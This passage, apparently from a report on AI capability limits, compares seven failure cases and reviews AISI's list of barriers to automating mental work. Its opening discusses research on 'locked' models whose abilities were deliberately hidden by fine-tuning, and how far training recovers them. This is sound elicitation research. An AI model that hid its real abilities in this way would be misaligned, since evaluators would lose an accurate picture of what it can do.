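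Fine-tuning depends on good examples. Models trained on examples from a weaker model outperformed it but didn't reach their full hidden ability. On a task that involved explaining errors in code, good examples from another source never recovered the full ability, but examples in the style the model had originally learned did. When researchers had only weak examples but could recognise good answers, rewarding the model's better attempts often worked, unless the examples were too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable once models surpass the people who write the examples. Fine-tuning also can't show what a model would gain from tools or a scaffold.

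Researchers added these locks by fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to remove the same way. Greenblatt and colleagues got broadly similar results with models locked from the start of training, but only on a toy task.

Gazak and colleagues' 2026 work on spatial reasoning tested models whose abilities nobody had deliberately hidden. In most of them, training on 1,000 examples helped less once the dots changed colour. In the locked models, whose abilities had been deliberately hidden, a little training on one task also released the others. The spatial training therefore probably taught the models something narrow as well as releasing abilities they already had. As a rule, a large gain from a few examples that carries over to new tasks is strong evidence of a hidden ability, while a modest gain from a thousand examples is ambiguous.

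### The seven cases compared

The table lists a test only if the evidence for the failure meets it.

| Failure | What people tried | What it changed | Claim that survives | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Better prompt, retained reasoning, newer models | From 0.5% to 99.9% | None | Best model and valid tasks, at launch only |
| New puzzles for 42 cents each | Synthetic practice, test-time training, program search | From 24% to about 32% offline; over 90% for a commercial model | A narrower one, about offline systems on a budget | Valid tasks, motivated attempts |
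| Long exact procedures | Supplied rule, voting on each step, code | From about 8 disks to 20 with voting, and no failure with code | The model alone cannot, beyond some length | Valid tasks, positive control, model generations, located cause |
| Long tasks done dependably | Newer models, other scaffolds, notes, repeated attempts | Much longer tasks, little gain in consistency | The model with general tools cannot | Best model, valid tasks, positive control, motivated attempts; model generations in part |
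| Open-ended research | More reasoning, time to explore, automatic restarts, another model and harness | Better data and writing, same main faults | Perhaps the model with general tools cannot | Positive control |
| Spatial reasoning from images | Text versions, prompts, fine-tuning | Simple dot patterns largely repaired, crowded scenes not | The model alone cannot, on crowded or very exact pictures | Valid tasks, positive control |
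| False statements | Penalties for guessing, more reasoning, web search | Far fewer guesses; half or more of unsupported claims remain with search | The model alone lacks many facts; unsettled with tools | Best model and located cause, for missing facts only |

No failure meets all seven tests. The best-explained one is that models can't carry out a very long procedure alone, but it matters least in practice because a few lines of code avoid it. Failure at open-ended research matters far more, but the evidence for it is two rejected papers and some narrower physics experiments.

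The evidence for a lasting gap is broadest for dependability on long tasks. Agents often failed a task that they had solved in another run, which is an unusually good positive control because it rules out a broken task or a missing skill. OpenAI's researchers have a strong incentive to get good work out of their own agents, yet those agents still fail or need help on most tasks that fill a working day. However, nobody has located the cause of the inconsistency or shown that gains level off when the best model, several attempts and an independent checker are combined. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on those day-long tasks has also risen quickly, so only the inconsistency has held steady across model generations.

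Different remedies worked in different cases. Most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from newer models, while most of the improvement on the Tower of Hanoi came from outside software. Some models now guess much less, perhaps partly because of a change in what benchmarks reward. Research is the only case in which the main faults remained after every remedy, but it is also among the least tested.

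### The AI Security Institute's list, a year later

In October 2025, AISI published a list of barriers between current AI and systems that could automate most mental work. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the full report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, draws on interviews, published research and a workshop. It covers eight limitations, and the summary discusses six.

| Limitation | Sign of progress that AISI suggested | What has changed since |
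|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes | Little: in November, METR still found models weaker at work that calls for judgement |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons | A lot: from about two hours to at least 16 at 50% success |
| Complex environments | Field tests, such as running a vending machine at a profit | Some: agents finish more real research tasks alone but are erratic at everyday office work |
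| Reliability | Better scores on hallucination tests and long chains of reasoning | Some: fewer guesses, little gain in consistency |
| Adaptability | Methods that let a model update its own parameters | Split: models now learn new games within a session, but did not improve over 30 rounds of a board game |
| Original insight | Confirmed AI hypotheses, AI-written papers in leading journals | Some: a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős, but two rejected research papers |

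The largest change is in long tasks. AISI used METR's doubling time of about seven months to project that models would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours METR reported in May 2026. At seven months per doubling, models would get there in two years, in spring 2028. The 16-hour estimate is very uncertain, and a 50% success rate is far from dependable.

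Progress has been fastest where success is easy to check. When software can grade an answer, developers can use the grades to train the next model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some of the areas it tests was doubling every eight months.

### Missing faculties or matters of degree

Experts disagree about whether overcoming the remaining limitations will take a new kind of system. Some of the experts AISI describes expect larger language models to be enough, while others think a fundamental change of method will be needed. AISI mostly interviewed people in the first group, so its list may understate the second view. Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress so far to more computing power, and are unsure how long adding more will keep working.

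The case for missing abilities is that models' failures depend more on the kind of task than on its difficulty. A person who could repair a large program in a day could probably also notice that an experiment was too small. Claude Opus 4.8 did the engineering well but drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts. In *DiscoverPhysics*, the models never suspected the invisible particles, though a model that was only slightly too weak should have suspected them occasionally.

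More time, money and reasoning effort improved the research papers but didn't remove their main faults either. An and colleagues found small models that had the individual skills but could not coordinate them, which suggests that coordination is a distinct ability. Learning on the job is the clearest candidate for a missing ability. A deployed model's parameters stay the same however much work it does, and AISI notes that current systems arguably have no natural way to keep learning from experience on their own. Some experts it interviewed thought AI could not automate most mental work without one.

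ARC-AGI-3 supports the view that AI limitations can be matters of degree. ARC Prize designed its games to test whether models lack the ability to learn something new without instructions, and scores under 1% in March suggested that they did. Within eight months, models from the same companies solved nearly all the games, and no announcement credited a new kind of system. The low scores did not have to mean that the ability was missing.

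Gradual improvement can also look like an ability appearing suddenly, as when a steadily falling error rate finally lets a model finish a large Tower of Hanoi. The same may be true of research, where one bad early decision can spoil a whole project. Differences between small models also support this reading, since a Qwen model managed a combination of skills that a Llama model of the same size could not, which would not have happened if language models in general lacked the faculty for combining those skills.

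A failure that is a matter of degree should become less common as general ability rises, even when nobody works on it specifically, while one caused by a missing faculty should stay about as common even as other scores climb. Most of the failures here, including those on long tasks, spatial puzzles and learning new games, have followed the first pattern. Agents' inconsistency has followed the second for two years, which makes it the best evidence for a missing faculty among these cases. That evidence is not conclusive, because developers may not have trained for consistency. A training run that rewarded consistent success would be a fairly direct test.

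Learning on the job is harder to settle in this way, because a larger model's parameters would still be fixed. Whether the gap lasts depends on whether notes and retained reasoning can substitute for updating the parameters. Notes and retained reasoning were enough for a few hundred moves of an unfamiliar game. In a job that lasts months, the notes would have to hold everything a new employee gradually stops needing to look up.
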